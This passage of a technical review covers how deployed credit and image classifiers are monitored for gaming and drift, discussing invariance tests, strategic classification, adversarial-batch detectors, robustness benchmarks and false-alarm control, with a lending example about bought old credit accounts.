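The number of feature sets to test doubles with each added feature. Ten features give 1,024 sets, and the 312 features that Federal Reserve staff considered for their credit score would give about 10⁹⁴. In a study of yeast genes, Peters and colleagues selected ten candidate causes for each gene, then tested only sets of up to three, which left 176. One of their quicker tests fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes, have the same mean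 and variance in each environment.

Peters and colleagues warn against splitting the data into environments by the outcome or by anything it influences. Application dates and regions are suitable because repayment does not affect them. But if a lender grouped borrowers by whether a debt collector had called them, repayment rates would differ between the groups even if nothing about lending had changed.

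### Replacing environments with time

Lenders often do not know when conditions changed. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2018) therefore uses the order of the observations instead of known environments. The method tests whether one linear equation, with normally distributed noise of constant variance, relates the outcome to the features in S throughout the sequence. The features may change in any way at any time.

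To test for invariance in sequential data, the analyst fits a regression to the whole sequence and rescales its residuals. The analyst then divides the sequence at a grid of possible change points, compares pairs of blocks for differences in slope or residual variance, and combines the results, for instance by taking the largest difference. Repeating the calculation on many simulations of random noise shows how large the combined result would be by chance. Because the simulations account for the number of comparisons, the analyst can test many possible change points instead of guessing one date.

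Pfister and colleagues explain that using a drift detector to find change points, and treating the periods between them as environments, can invalidate the 5% guarantee if the detector uses the features. They also explain that a detector that uses only the outcome can miss changes in the features altogether.

They also give an example of a violation that simple residual checks miss. In the first 100 observations, the outcome rises by one unit for each one-unit increase in the feature, and in the next 100 it falls by one unit. A regression on all 200 has a slope of about zero, and its residuals have the same mean and variance in both halves. Regressing the residuals on the feature within each half reveals the reversal. A lender that tracked only its model's average error could overlook a similar change.

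The method's final output is a poor alarm because it can be the same whether or not something has changed. If nothing changes, the tests accept the empty set and the method reports no causes. If something directly changes the outcome, such as a recession that makes everyone less likely to repay, Pfister and colleagues expect the tests to reject every set, and the method again reports no causes. A lender has to look at the result for each set to tell these situations apart. The lender also needs a different test for repayment, because a yes/no outcome does not fit a linear equation with normal noise.

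### Gaming as an intervention

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, apply causal models to people who respond to a classifier. A person with features x chooses the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the classifier's score and c is the cost of the action. The action is an intervention on the person's features. Whether it also changes the outcome depends on the direction of causation.

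A software company might favour job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond by contributing more become better employees. But if good programmers simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise an applicant's score without improving their skill.

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier encourages as the average outcome after people respond minus the average outcome before. They say the classifier incentivises improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise. In case B the average repayment rate is 80% before and after, so the improvement is zero. Because the definition uses an average, a classifier can count as encouraging improvement even if many individuals game it.

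Gaming changes the meaning of a proxy by mixing people who have the same record for different reasons. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that if people change only non-causal features, the new outcome rate for a record is a weighted average of the original rates of everyone who ends up with it. Case B is an example of this.

The result is different if people change a true cause. Suppose 250 applicants without a steady income found one. In the example, they would then repay at 95%, like everyone else with a steady income, so that group would grow but its repayment rate would stay the same. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that a model faces only covariate shift if all its features are causal and independent of the causes the lender does not observe.

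A classifier can use non-causal features without encouraging gaming. Miller and colleagues construct one that uses only an effect of the outcome and still encourages improvement, because changing the cause and the effect together takes people less effort than changing the effect alone. In the hiring example, this might happen if a good programming course also made it easier to contribute to open-source projects.

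Labelling a feature causal also does not protect it from fraud. Income may cause repayment, but the lender sees only recorded income, which in a causal model is an effect of real income. Someone can forge a payslip to change the record without changing their income, which makes the record a proxy that people can game.

### What causal features can guarantee when people respond

Two papers from 2026 examine how well a model performs after people respond to it, depending on the features it uses.

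Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, consider a bank that observes causal features, such as income, and spurious ones, such as education. In their example, education predicts repayment only because socioeconomic status, which is hidden, affects both. They prove that under certain conditions a classifier using only causal features makes no errors once people have responded to it.

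Suppose, for example, that a loan applicant repays if their income plus help from their family reaches $50,000, and the family gives either nothing or $10,000. The bank cannot observe the help, so it cannot tell whether applicants earning between $40,000 and $50,000 would repay. It sets its cut-off at $50,000. If every applicant can and will raise their income by $10,000 to get a loan, everyone in the uncertain range moves up to the cut-off and repays. Anyone still below the cut-off earns less than $40,000 and would default. The classifier therefore makes no errors, and this remains true if applicants are willing to raise their income by more than $10,000.

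The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The causal features and the hidden variable must fully determine the outcome, and increasing a causal feature must never make the outcome worse. A limited effort must also be enough to move any applicant out of the uncertain range, and applicants must be willing to make it. This assumption about effort fails for the many borrowers who cannot raise their income by $10,000 to get a loan.

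If the outcome also involves chance, Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result. They measure loss by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. After people respond, the loss of the best causal classifier trained on data from before the response has an upper limit, set by the uncertainty about the hidden variable and the randomness of the outcome. The loss of classifiers that also use spurious features has no such limit, because people can change those features until the old association is badly wrong.

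The causal classifier is still not always better, because it discards spurious features that may remain useful if people change them only a little. In simulations with one causal and one spurious feature, the best classifier put less weight on the spurious feature as people's budgets grew, and eventually ignored it. A classifier that used both features did poorly when budgets were larger than it had been trained for, but the causal classifier did not.

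In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) give the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. Installing safety features changes the real risk of a claim, while choosing another colour changes only the prediction. The paper also shows that the causal parents are not always the best choice among stable features. Some effects of an outcome are hard to manipulate. For example, a laboratory result may be an effect of a disease that the patient cannot alter.

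Kühne and colleagues' alternative to the parents is the "stable blanket", which contains the parents, the direct effects of the outcome that manipulation cannot reach, and the other direct causes of those effects. They prove that a model based on the stable blanket does at least as well as one based on the parents against an opponent that tries to maximise the model's loss, and against one that tries to get the highest or lowest average prediction, net of costs. Against opponents with other aims, the model based on the parents can do better.

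They also prove that no model has a lower worst-case loss than the stable blanket if people can intervene strongly enough to destroy the information in the features it leaves out. Without that condition, the stable blanket can leave out features that would lower the worst-case loss. In one of their examples, the outcome is a coin toss and people control a switch. A signal always matches the outcome when the switch is off, but is occasionally wrong when it is on. The stable blanket excludes the signal because the switch affects it, so it always predicts 50%. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time with the switch on, a model that uses it has a mean squared error of at most 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the stable blanket.

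These theorems assume that nobody can intervene directly on the outcome and that the model's owner knows which features people can change. The owner must also know the causal graph or estimate it from past environments. Kühne and colleagues warn that a set of features that was invariant in the training environments may not stay invariant after deployment.

Both papers examine how to choose features for a model, and neither measures how quickly an invariance test would detect gaming. They support using stable features where an owner can identify them. The case for using the same features in an alarm is much weaker, because gaming leaves their relation to the outcome unchanged.

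### No test works for every continuous feature

The old-account feature was easy to test because it had only two values, so the lender could compare holders with holders and non-holders with non-holders. Twenty yes/no features have more than a million possible combinations, and most would have too few applicants to compare. With a continuous feature such as exact income, hardly any two applicants share a value.

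In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove a limit on such tests when the features in S are continuous. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution that satisfies the hypothesis, its chance of detecting any particular violation is also at most 5%, however large the sample, so it is no more useful than raising an alarm at random one time in 20.

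A useful test needs an assumption, for example that repayment changes smoothly with income. If the assumption is wrong, the test can raise false alarms. Suppose a lender models repayment as a straight-line function of income, but repayment levels off at high incomes. If the new applicants are richer, the line will overestimate their repayment, and a comparison of residuals may indicate a violation of invariance when only the income distribution, P(X), has changed.

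Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. A lender would fit two regressions on the features in S, one to predict repayment and the other to predict whether an applicant belongs to the old period or the new one. It would then multiply the two residuals for each applicant and test whether the average product differs from zero. The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the sample size n grows. Flexible regression methods can often achieve this.

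The test still cannot detect every violation. In the earlier example of a slope that reverses, the products are positive for some values of the feature and negative for others, so their average can be zero. A lender worried about such reversals also has to compare slopes.

### Violations without manipulation

A correctly detected violation may have a cause other than gaming. A recession can make people with the same record more likely to default. Hidden causes and changes in how the lender selects borrowers can also produce violations.

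Suppose that savings and carefulness both help people repay, but the lender does not observe carefulness. Among 500 applicants with large savings, 80% are careful. The careful ones repay at 95% and the others at 75%, so the group averages 91%. Then 250 people with small savings, half of them careful, build up large savings to qualify. They now repay at the same two rates, so the newcomers average 85% and all 750 people with large savings average 89%. P(Y|X) has changed for a feature that truly causes repayment, even though every newcomer may have become a safer borrower. This is why Horowitz and Rosenfeld need causal features to be independent of unobserved causes.

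A lender learns outcomes only for the loans it grants, so a change in how it selects borrowers can affect the test. Suppose it used to lend to all 500 holders of old accounts, of whom 450 repaid. It then introduces an interview that screens out only 25 of the 50 who would have defaulted. The repayment rate on its loans to holders rises from 90% to 94.7%, and the z-statistic has an absolute value of about 2.8. The test indicates a violation, although the applicants have not changed. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) mention selection of this general kind as a way in which both the distribution of a cause and its relation to an effect can change between datasets.

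The lender may be able to rule out some of these explanations from its own records. If the violation began the week it introduced interviews, it should compare only applicants who went through the same process. Hidden causes are harder to rule out because the data don't measure them directly.

### When the outcome causes the features

The argument for causal parents assumes that the model's inputs include some of them. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish causal prediction, in which the inputs cause the outcome, from anticausal prediction, in which the outcome causes the inputs. Recognising handwritten digits is their example of an anticausal task, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image and the model infers that intention from the image.

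Much of spam and malware detection is also anticausal. An email contains certain words because its author is sending spam, and adding those words to an honest email would not make it spam. Similarly, a malicious program contains certain instructions because its author wants it to steal data.

In anticausal tasks, where the label Y causes the features X, Schölkopf and colleagues treat P(X|Y) as the stable mechanism, so a change in P(Y) produces label shift. If spam fell from half of all email to a tenth, a test of whether P(Y|X) is invariant would report a violation, even though spammers had not changed their tactics.

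A mail provider could test P(X|Y) instead, by checking whether a word such as "prize" is still equally common within spam and within honest email. The test would pass if only the volume of spam changed. It would fail if spammers avoided the word to get past the filter, but also if they switched to a different product. The provider would still need correct labels, which are hardest to obtain for the messages that fool its filter.

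There may be no set of features stable enough to build a spam filter on. If the inputs include no causes of spam, and spammers can alter every feature that their intention affects, the stable blanket is empty. Within that theory, the best the model can then do is give every email the same probability of being spam. Even this prediction fails if the volume of spam changes, because the theory assumes that nobody intervenes on the outcome.

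### What a violation or a pass means

If S contains all the model's inputs, a violation is concept drift as defined earlier. For some records, people now have different outcomes than people with the same records had before, so the relation the model learned is out of date for them. Gaming can cause this, but so can a recession, a hidden cause or a new selection process. If a lender tests only some of the inputs, a change in the inputs it leaves out can also produce a violation.

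If S contains exactly the causal parents, gaming other features cannot cause a violation. In the example, the test on steady income passes in cases B and C, even though the default rate among people with old accounts has risen from 10% to 16.7% or 20%. The features that make a model hardest to game are therefore the wrong ones for detecting gaming. To detect the purchase of old accounts, the lender has to include the accounts in the test. A violation for the causal parents suggests something else, such as a direct change in how people repay, a hidden cause, a change in selection or a mistake in identifying the parents.

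The two tests are more informative together. If the hypothesis fails for the old account and holds for income, as in cases B and C, the account has become less useful as a proxy while income affects repayment as before. Gaming would produce this pattern, but so would a decision by credit bureaus to copy old accounts onto more people's records, even if no applicant tried to influence the lender. To establish intent, the lender would need other evidence, such as when and how the accounts appeared. It would also have to know the causes of repayment and measure them reliably.

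Passing an invariance test is weak evidence that a model is safe. The sample may have been too small, or the test may have been unsuited to the kind of change that occurred. Like any monitor that tracks only traffic, the test also cannot detect fragility that nobody has exploited. For example, before anyone starts selling old accounts, the invariance hypothesis can hold for every set of features, including those with account age, even if applicants could easily buy an old account later.

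Even lasting invariance would not make a fitted model robust. In simulations by Kühne and colleagues, the true relation never changed, but people facing a model based on invariant features shifted their records towards ones for which the model had estimated that relation poorly. This raised the model's error, though by less when the training sample was larger.

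## Controlled experiments on what each kind of test detects

With live data, nobody knows for certain what has changed, so when a monitor raises no alarm, either nothing changed or the monitor missed it. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by making the change themselves. In one recent experiment, they weakened the relation between a feature and the outcome without changing the inputs. In another, they altered the inputs to fool a classifier.

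### Weakening one cause in a simulator

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the source of the earlier example about late labels, uses a survey of mental health in the technology industry. A classifier uses 22 answers to predict whether the respondent has sought treatment.

The researchers first built a simulator of the survey. An algorithm proposed a causal graph of the answers, and they fitted an equation for each answer given its direct causes. They then checked that the simulated respondents resembled the real ones. The classifier's precision was 0.796 on both groups.

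Next they imagined that employees were losing faith in professional help. People still report that their mental health interferes with their work, but this leads fewer of them to seek treatment. If β₀ is the original strength of that link in the simulator, its strength at step k is

β_k = (1 − 0.025k) × β₀

After 20 steps, the link was half as strong. The researchers generated 500 new respondents at each step. In the simulator, treatment has no effect on the other answers, so the input distribution stayed the same.

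Precision fell from 0.783 to 0.688 because the classifier still used work interference as a strong sign of treatment and so produced more false positives. Precision was 0.683 at step 6, recovered to 0.749 at step 7 and reached its lowest value, 0.644, at step 12. With 500 respondents per step, the margin of error for precision is about five percentage points, so much of the variation between steps is probably chance.

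The paper defines the breaking point as the degree of weakening at which precision falls below 0.7, which is 40% better than random guessing. The researchers estimated it at about 35% from a rolling average, although precision at exactly 35% was 0.717 in the step-by-step results. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the simulation 50 times and recorded when precision first stayed below 0.7 for three steps in a row. The average was 32.7%, with a 95% interval from 20.6% to 44.4%, so they treat the breaking point as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Three alternative causal graphs, one of them deliberately implausible, gave breaking points between 30% and 40%.

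### What the monitors registered

The researchers ran several monitors at every step. One raised an alarm when the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence among the 22 inputs exceeded 0.1. Another compressed each record to five numbers, rebuilt it, and raised an alarm if the reconstruction error was unusually large. A third used labels and raised an alarm when precision fell by more than five percentage points. The table shows selected steps.

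| Weakening of the link | Precision | KS p-value for work interference | Jensen-Shannon alarm | Reconstruction alarm | Precision alarm with immediate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.783 | 0.556 | no | no | no |
| 5% | 0.777 | 0.396 | yes | no | no |
| 15% | 0.683 | 0.872 | yes | no | yes |
| 30% | 0.644 | 0.245 | yes | no | yes |
| 32.5% | 0.676 | 0.557 | no | no | yes |
| 50% | 0.688 | 1.000 | yes | no | yes |

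The Jensen-Shannon alarm went off at 14 of the 21 measurements, counting the baseline. All 14 were false alarms about the inputs, whose distribution never changed. The alarm also tracked the loss of precision poorly. It went off when precision had barely changed and stayed off at 32.5%, when precision was well below the threshold.

The KS test never found a significant change in work interference. The researchers also applied it to the outcome, and they state in the table caption that the p-values stayed well above 0.05 at every step. However, the table gives a p-value of 0.004 for the outcome at step 12. It was 1.000 at the next two steps, so the low value was probably due to chance. A lender could not use the test on the outcome during a blind period, because it requires outcomes.

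The respondents' ages gave a more persistent false signal. The p-value for age was 0.05 or lower at eight of the 21 measurements, when chance would produce about one. The experiment never altered the ages, so the most likely explanation is a small, fixed difference between the reference sample and the simulated ages. A monitor with an imperfect reference sample can keep raising alarms even when the incoming data have not changed.

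The failure of the label-free monitors was inevitable, because only P(Y|X) had changed.

The precision monitor did better. Precision is the rate of positive outcomes among people with a positive prediction, so comparing it between periods tests invariance with a single feature, the prediction. The classifier made about 280 positive predictions at the start and 265 at the last step. The formula used earlier for holders of old accounts gives a z of about 2.5 for the fall in precision, which is significant at the 5% level. In live data this would be a rough substitute for a test on all the inputs, because precision can also change when the mix of people with positive predictions changes.

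With immediate labels, the precision alarm first went off at step 6, stopped for three steps and then stayed on from step 10. With labels delayed by a week, all of this happened four steps later. With a one-month delay, the alarm never went off, but only because the simulation was too short. Its 20 steps cover about 33 days, and a month's delay is 18 steps, so the first alarm would have come at step 24.

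The breaking point in this simulation measures how well the classifier tolerates a change in P(Y|X). It does not measure adversarial fragility, because nobody in the simulation manipulates anything.

The method is a stress test that an owner can run before deployment, not a running invariance test. It requires labelled data to fit the simulator and a guess about which relation might weaken. The researchers also weakened the causal links of four other influential features by up to half, and none of these changes brought the classifier to its breaking point. An owner could conclude that the link between work interference and treatment deserves the closest watch, but would need outcomes from after deployment to find out whether that link has changed.

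### Detecting a batch of altered images

Drift statistics are more likely to detect a change when somebody alters the inputs. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting simulated shifts that varied in size and in the share of data affected. The best method used an already trained classifier to reduce each input to fewer numbers, then ran a two-sample test on the results.

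*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to images altered to fool a classifier. Its test compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the classifier's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its final prediction. The test needs no true labels, so it is a drift statistic.

Earlier detectors of this kind mostly used maximum mean discrepancy, which is most sensitive to differences between the centres of two distributions. Zhou and colleagues argue that adversarial images often differ from clean ones in other ways. Their features may be more or less spread out, and they tend to lie close to the boundary between two predictions, where a little random noise has a large effect. The new test has one statistic for each of these patterns.

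The first is the variance discrepancy. For a set of images with features f(x) and a kernel k that scores similarity, the spread is

V = E[k(f(x), f(x))] − E[k(f(x), f(x′))]

where x and x′ are two images drawn independently from the set. With the Gaussian kernel in these experiments, the first term is 1, so V is one minus the average similarity of two images. The variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the V of the clean set and the V of the new batch.

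The second statistic, the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures stability. The software adds random noise to each image 200 times and records how the classifier's features vary together, which gives one covariance matrix per image. The statistic compares the matrices from the clean set with those from the new batch, using the same formula as maximum mean discrepancy.

USAD combines the two statistics, giving less weight to information they share. A permutation test sets the alarm level so that a clean batch triggers an alarm at most 5% of the time.

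In the main experiment, the classifier sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten categories. The attack could change each pixel's brightness by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. When every image in the batch was adversarial, the detection rates were as follows.

| Test | Batch of 10 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
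| Covariance discrepancy | 49% | 83% | 100% |
| USAD (both combined) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SAMMD, an earlier detector based on maximum mean discrepancy | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| MMD-DUAL, which combines several kernels | 75% | 98% | 100% |

These rates depend on a fairly strong attack. When the attack could change each pixel by only 1, the variance discrepancy detected between 26% and 79% of batches of 50, depending on the attack method. Zhou and colleagues found that their tests detected fewer batches when the attack aimed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier.

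These results may not carry over to loan applications. USAD needs a classifier with suitable internal features, which a model made of decision trees may not have. It also relies on adversarial changes making an input unusually sensitive to noise. Someone who buys an old credit account submits a real record that looks like a good borrower's. That record may not be near the lender's cut-off, so it may not be unusually sensitive to noise.

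### When most of the batch is clean

A batch is easy to detect when all its images are adversarial. In batches of 50 with the pixel limit of 4, USAD's detection rate was 90% when 20 of the images were adversarial and 35% when only 10 were. With 10, the variance discrepancy alone had a detection rate of 78%. Combining statistics can therefore reduce a test's power if one of them adds mostly noise.

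Zhou and colleagues also tried lower shares, with a stronger attack that could change each pixel by 8 and a reference set of 100 clean images. The table gives USAD's alarm rates.

| Adversarial share of the batch | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | none present | 6% | 7% |

At a share of 1%, the alarm rate was barely above the 5% expected for clean batches, and four tests based on maximum mean discrepancy did no better. At a share of 10%, the best of the four detected 58% of batches of 1,000.

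Larger batches have a limited benefit because the reference set stays the same size. With n reference images and m new ones, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m). For 100 reference images, it rises only from 33 to 91 as the batch grows from 50 to 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. An operator who wants to detect rare attacks therefore needs a large reference set as well as large batches.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that halving the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample. The same inverse-square rule limits the KS test. By this rule, matching the 96% detection rate would take about 730 images in each set when the adversarial share is 5%, and about 18,000 when it is 1%. USAD has a stronger initial signal than a simple drift statistic, but dilution weakens it in the same way.

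Inspecting images one at a time also has this problem. If 10 of 1,000 images are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 50 clean images.

### Telling an attack from a harmless change

Zhou and colleagues tested how their statistics respond to a non-adversarial difference in the data. They compared 50-image batches from CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection of clean images in the same ten categories as CIFAR-10, with fully adversarial batches.

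The covariance discrepancy raised an alarm for 7.8% of the harmless batches and the variance discrepancy for 9.8%, both above the intended 5%. Both detected every adversarial batch. The readings for the two kinds of batch hardly overlapped, so the statistics still detected 99.6% and 99.9% of the adversarial batches when the alarm level was raised so that only 1% of the harmless batches exceeded it.

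This result is better than the population stability index's in the earlier loan example, where honest growth and gaming produced the same value. USAD's statistics are meant to detect patterns that attacks on image classifiers tend to leave, while the index responds to any change in the shares.

However, the experiment covers only one harmless change, CIFAR-10.1, and a different camera or an unfamiliar type of image might affect the statistics more. The adversarial batches also contained no clean images. Mixing in clean images lowers the statistics, so a batch with only a few adversarial images could resemble a harmless change. An operator would also need examples of harmless changes in advance to choose the higher alarm level.

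### The missing comparison

No study cited here runs both a drift statistic and an invariance test on the same manipulated data. The survey experiment changed P(Y|X) without manipulation, and the image experiments manipulated inputs without testing whether their relation to the true labels had changed. The label-free monitors failed in the survey experiment, where drift statistics had no signal to detect, and USAD often succeeded in the image experiments, where the signal was strong. These results therefore do not show which family of tests is better.

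A direct comparison could start with simulated borrowers whose reasons for repaying are known. The experimenter would let a growing share of them buy old accounts, run both kinds of test every month, and release the repayment outcomes after a realistic delay. The drift statistic would be faster, and the invariance test could separate gaming from honest growth. Which test gave a useful warning first would depend on the share of buyers, the delay in outcomes and how closely the buyers resembled the people who had left.

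### Testing the model itself

Both kinds of monitor can reveal fragility only after manipulated inputs arrive. Direct robustness testing is the only one of these approaches that measures fragility before anyone exploits it. The model's owner uses software to search for permitted changes to existing records that would make the model's predictions wrong. The model's robust accuracy is the share of records it still classifies correctly after this search.

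Measured robust accuracy gives a practical estimate of the worst-case loss defined in the first section. The search for damaging changes may miss some, so the true robust accuracy can be lower than the measured one. It can be higher only if the search allowed changes that nobody could make in reality.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more than 200 models of tabular data in this way. The table shows the range of results for five types of neural network with ordinary training.

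| Task | Accuracy on unaltered records | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 66–70% | 0–54% |
| Phishing detection | 93–94% | 9–58% |
| Botnet detection | 95–98% | 0–95% |
| Survival in intensive care | 72–80% | 5–61% |
| Malware detection | 93–99% | 93–97% |

In credit scoring, the five networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered records, but their robust accuracy was 54% for one, 8% for another, and between 0% and 2.4% for the other three. A lender choosing among them by ordinary accuracy would not have seen this difference. A drift statistic computed on the applications would have been identical for all five, because it doesn't depend on the model.

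The malware models may look safe only because the test was too weak to find their flaws. Each program has 24,222 features, and most of them appear in every rule that a valid record must satisfy, so a successful change is hard to find.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of fragility in image classifiers. Some adversarial images exploit features that predict the right answer in ordinary data but are easy to alter. These images tend to fool other models of the same type trained on the same data, because all of these models learn the same features. Other adversarial images exploit blind spots specific to one of the models.

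To separate the two, Crawford and colleagues trained further copies from different random starting points and checked whether an image that fooled the original also changed the copies' predictions. Images designed to fool only the original depended on accidents of its training. The original model classified about 86% of them correctly again after a small random rotation, crop or colour change. A robustness test therefore applies to the exact model tested. A deployed model that is retrained, even on the same data, may have different weaknesses and needs its own test.

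Newer types of model are not necessarily more robust. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested two tabular foundation models, the pre-trained type described earlier. On the credit-scoring data, their robust accuracy was 8.5% and 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised model. Showing one of the foundation models examples of manipulated records raised its robust accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2%. The best specialised model reached 81.5% after adversarial training (training on manipulated records with their correct labels).

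These scores cover only records that truly belong to one of the two classes, so a model that put every applicant in that class would score 100% but be useless. An owner therefore has to read robust accuracy together with the ordinary error rates.

### Which changes to allow

A robustness test's result also depends heavily on which changes the test permits. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks on tabular data by how often they succeed and how inconspicuous their changes are. *FraudBench* focuses on whether the altered record is valid. In its loan data, for example, the monthly instalment has to match the loan's size, interest rate and term.

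The researchers compared two ways of enforcing such rules, using the same model and the same limit on the size of the changes. The first method ignored the rules during the search and then discarded invalid records, which left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the model's prediction. The second followed the rules throughout the search and altered only features that a borrower could influence. It found an average of 2,832 such records, or roughly one in ten of the test records. A lender that used the first method would conclude that its model was almost impossible to fool.

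Limiting a test to realistic changes can also make a model look safer. On a set of online payments, a search limited to valid records found an average of 94 that changed the prediction. When it could alter only the features that a fraudster controls, it found four. The payment model relied mostly on information that fraudsters could not change, while the loan model relied on details that borrowers supplied. An owner can use this kind of test to find which features make a model fragile, then verify those features or give them less weight.

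*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* reports a milder effect on loans from the US lender Lending Club. When attacks could change only features such as income, card balances and the purpose of the loan, the models' AUROC fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88. Attacks of the same strength that could change any feature lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.78.

After adversarial training, the models had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 on the type of manipulation they had trained on, higher than on honest records, probably because they had learned to recognise traces of the simulated attack. The training also protected them against closely related attacks, but only weakly against random corruption of the features, so real borrowers who manipulated their records in another way might still succeed.

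Both loan studies limit the size of a change in rescaled units rather than money, so their results don't show how many applicants could afford to fool the model or would gain from doing so. Both also leave out piggybacking, the best-documented manipulation in credit scoring, in which borrowers paid a fee to change the age of their oldest account. *FraudBench* treats credit-bureau records as beyond the borrower's control, and *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* does not let applicants change the age of that account.

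The Federal Reserve study of piggybacking was in effect a direct robustness test with a narrower aim. It simulated a change that companies were already selling instead of searching for the most damaging one. This could not reveal unknown weaknesses, but it gave lenders useful measurements of a known one, showing how far scores would rise and for which borrowers. A lender could run the same test on its own model before deployment, without waiting for anyone to buy an account or default on a loan.

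## False alarms and monitors that estimate the harm of a change

An owner has to monitor a deployed model for as long as it is in use, and each check usually involves many tests. The survey experiment had 22 features. If 22 features are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%.

The Bonferroni correction brings this back to roughly 5%, but only for a single check. A lender that repeats the corrected check on fresh data every month has a 46% chance of a false alarm within a year and a 95% chance within five years. The lender could also correct for the number of months, but it would have to decide in advance how long to monitor, and each test would be less sensitive.

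### False alarms over 30 days

To measure false alarms, Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on Adult Income, a census dataset with 14 features and about 30,000 records. Each day's batch was a random sample of the reference data, so every alarm was false. In a separate test, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years over ten days and counted the days on which each detector raised an alarm. One of the five detectors, least-squares density difference (LSDD), estimates the difference between two distributions directly. The table gives averages over five repetitions, with detection rates for the ten days of drift.

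| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Detection, 5-year shift | Detection, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, alarm level 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Classifier test | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

The PSI raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 and none with batches of 300 or more. The chi-square rule given earlier predicts that a ten-bin PSI will exceed 0.2 by chance in about 35% of batches of 50, which is enough to cause an almost daily alarm with 14 features. For batches of 100, it predicts only about 2% per feature, far too few to explain 29 days of alarms. Rare categories probably account for the rest, because a small batch often contains none of them.

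A monitor may raise few false alarms simply because it is insensitive. MMD had very few false alarms, but it never detected the change in age, which affected only one of the 14 features. Singh attributes this to the default kernel settings.

The results for KS, LSDD and MMD are less reliable. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced their false alarms, but the paper's tables show the same counts with and without it. The "uncorrected" results may already include a correction, because even a single uncorrected test at the 5% level should produce about 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, more than any of these three detectors produced. The paper also gives the corrected level as 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is about 0.0036.

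### Tests that stay valid at every look

Some sequential tests let an operator look at the results after every case and stop at any time. They work like a betting game in which someone starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the bettor's expected wealth stays at $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, however long the game lasts. If it were higher, a bettor who stopped on reaching $20 would have more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. More generally, the chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by c is at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality.

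A conformal test martingale applies this idea to a model's predictions. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. Give each case a score for how strange it is, such as the gap between the outcome (1 or 0) and the predicted risk.
2. Find the p-value, which is the share of cases, including the new one, that are at least as strange. Break ties at random.
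3. Multiply the bettor's wealth by a factor that depends on the p-value, such as 1.5 − p.

If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair.

Suppose a lender compares each new loan with 99 old ones. A borrower with a predicted risk of 2% defaults, so the loan's strangeness score is 0.98. If only one old loan has a higher score, the p-value is between 0.01 and 0.02, and the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of about 1.48. A p-value of 0.5 would leave the wealth unchanged, and a p-value of 0.9 would reduce it by 40%. If every new loan had a p-value of 0.1, $1 would grow to more than $20 after nine loans, since 1.4⁹ is 20.7. Real monitoring would take longer because most borrowers still repay. Prinster and colleagues also split the wealth among several bets, including one that cases have become less strange.

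The 5% limit requires exchangeable data, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, but data are not if they have a trend or a seasonal pattern, or if each case resembles the one before. An advertising campaign can therefore set off a conformal martingale just as gaming can.

### Alarms in 135 of 135 runs

Han and Qu (2026) found in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* that the assumption can fail badly in practice. They studied a forecasting system on five real datasets, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. Three pre-trained forecasting models stayed fixed while a small additional model learned to correct their errors. A conformal martingale monitored how well the corrections worked, and in the full system an alarm made the additional model adapt faster.

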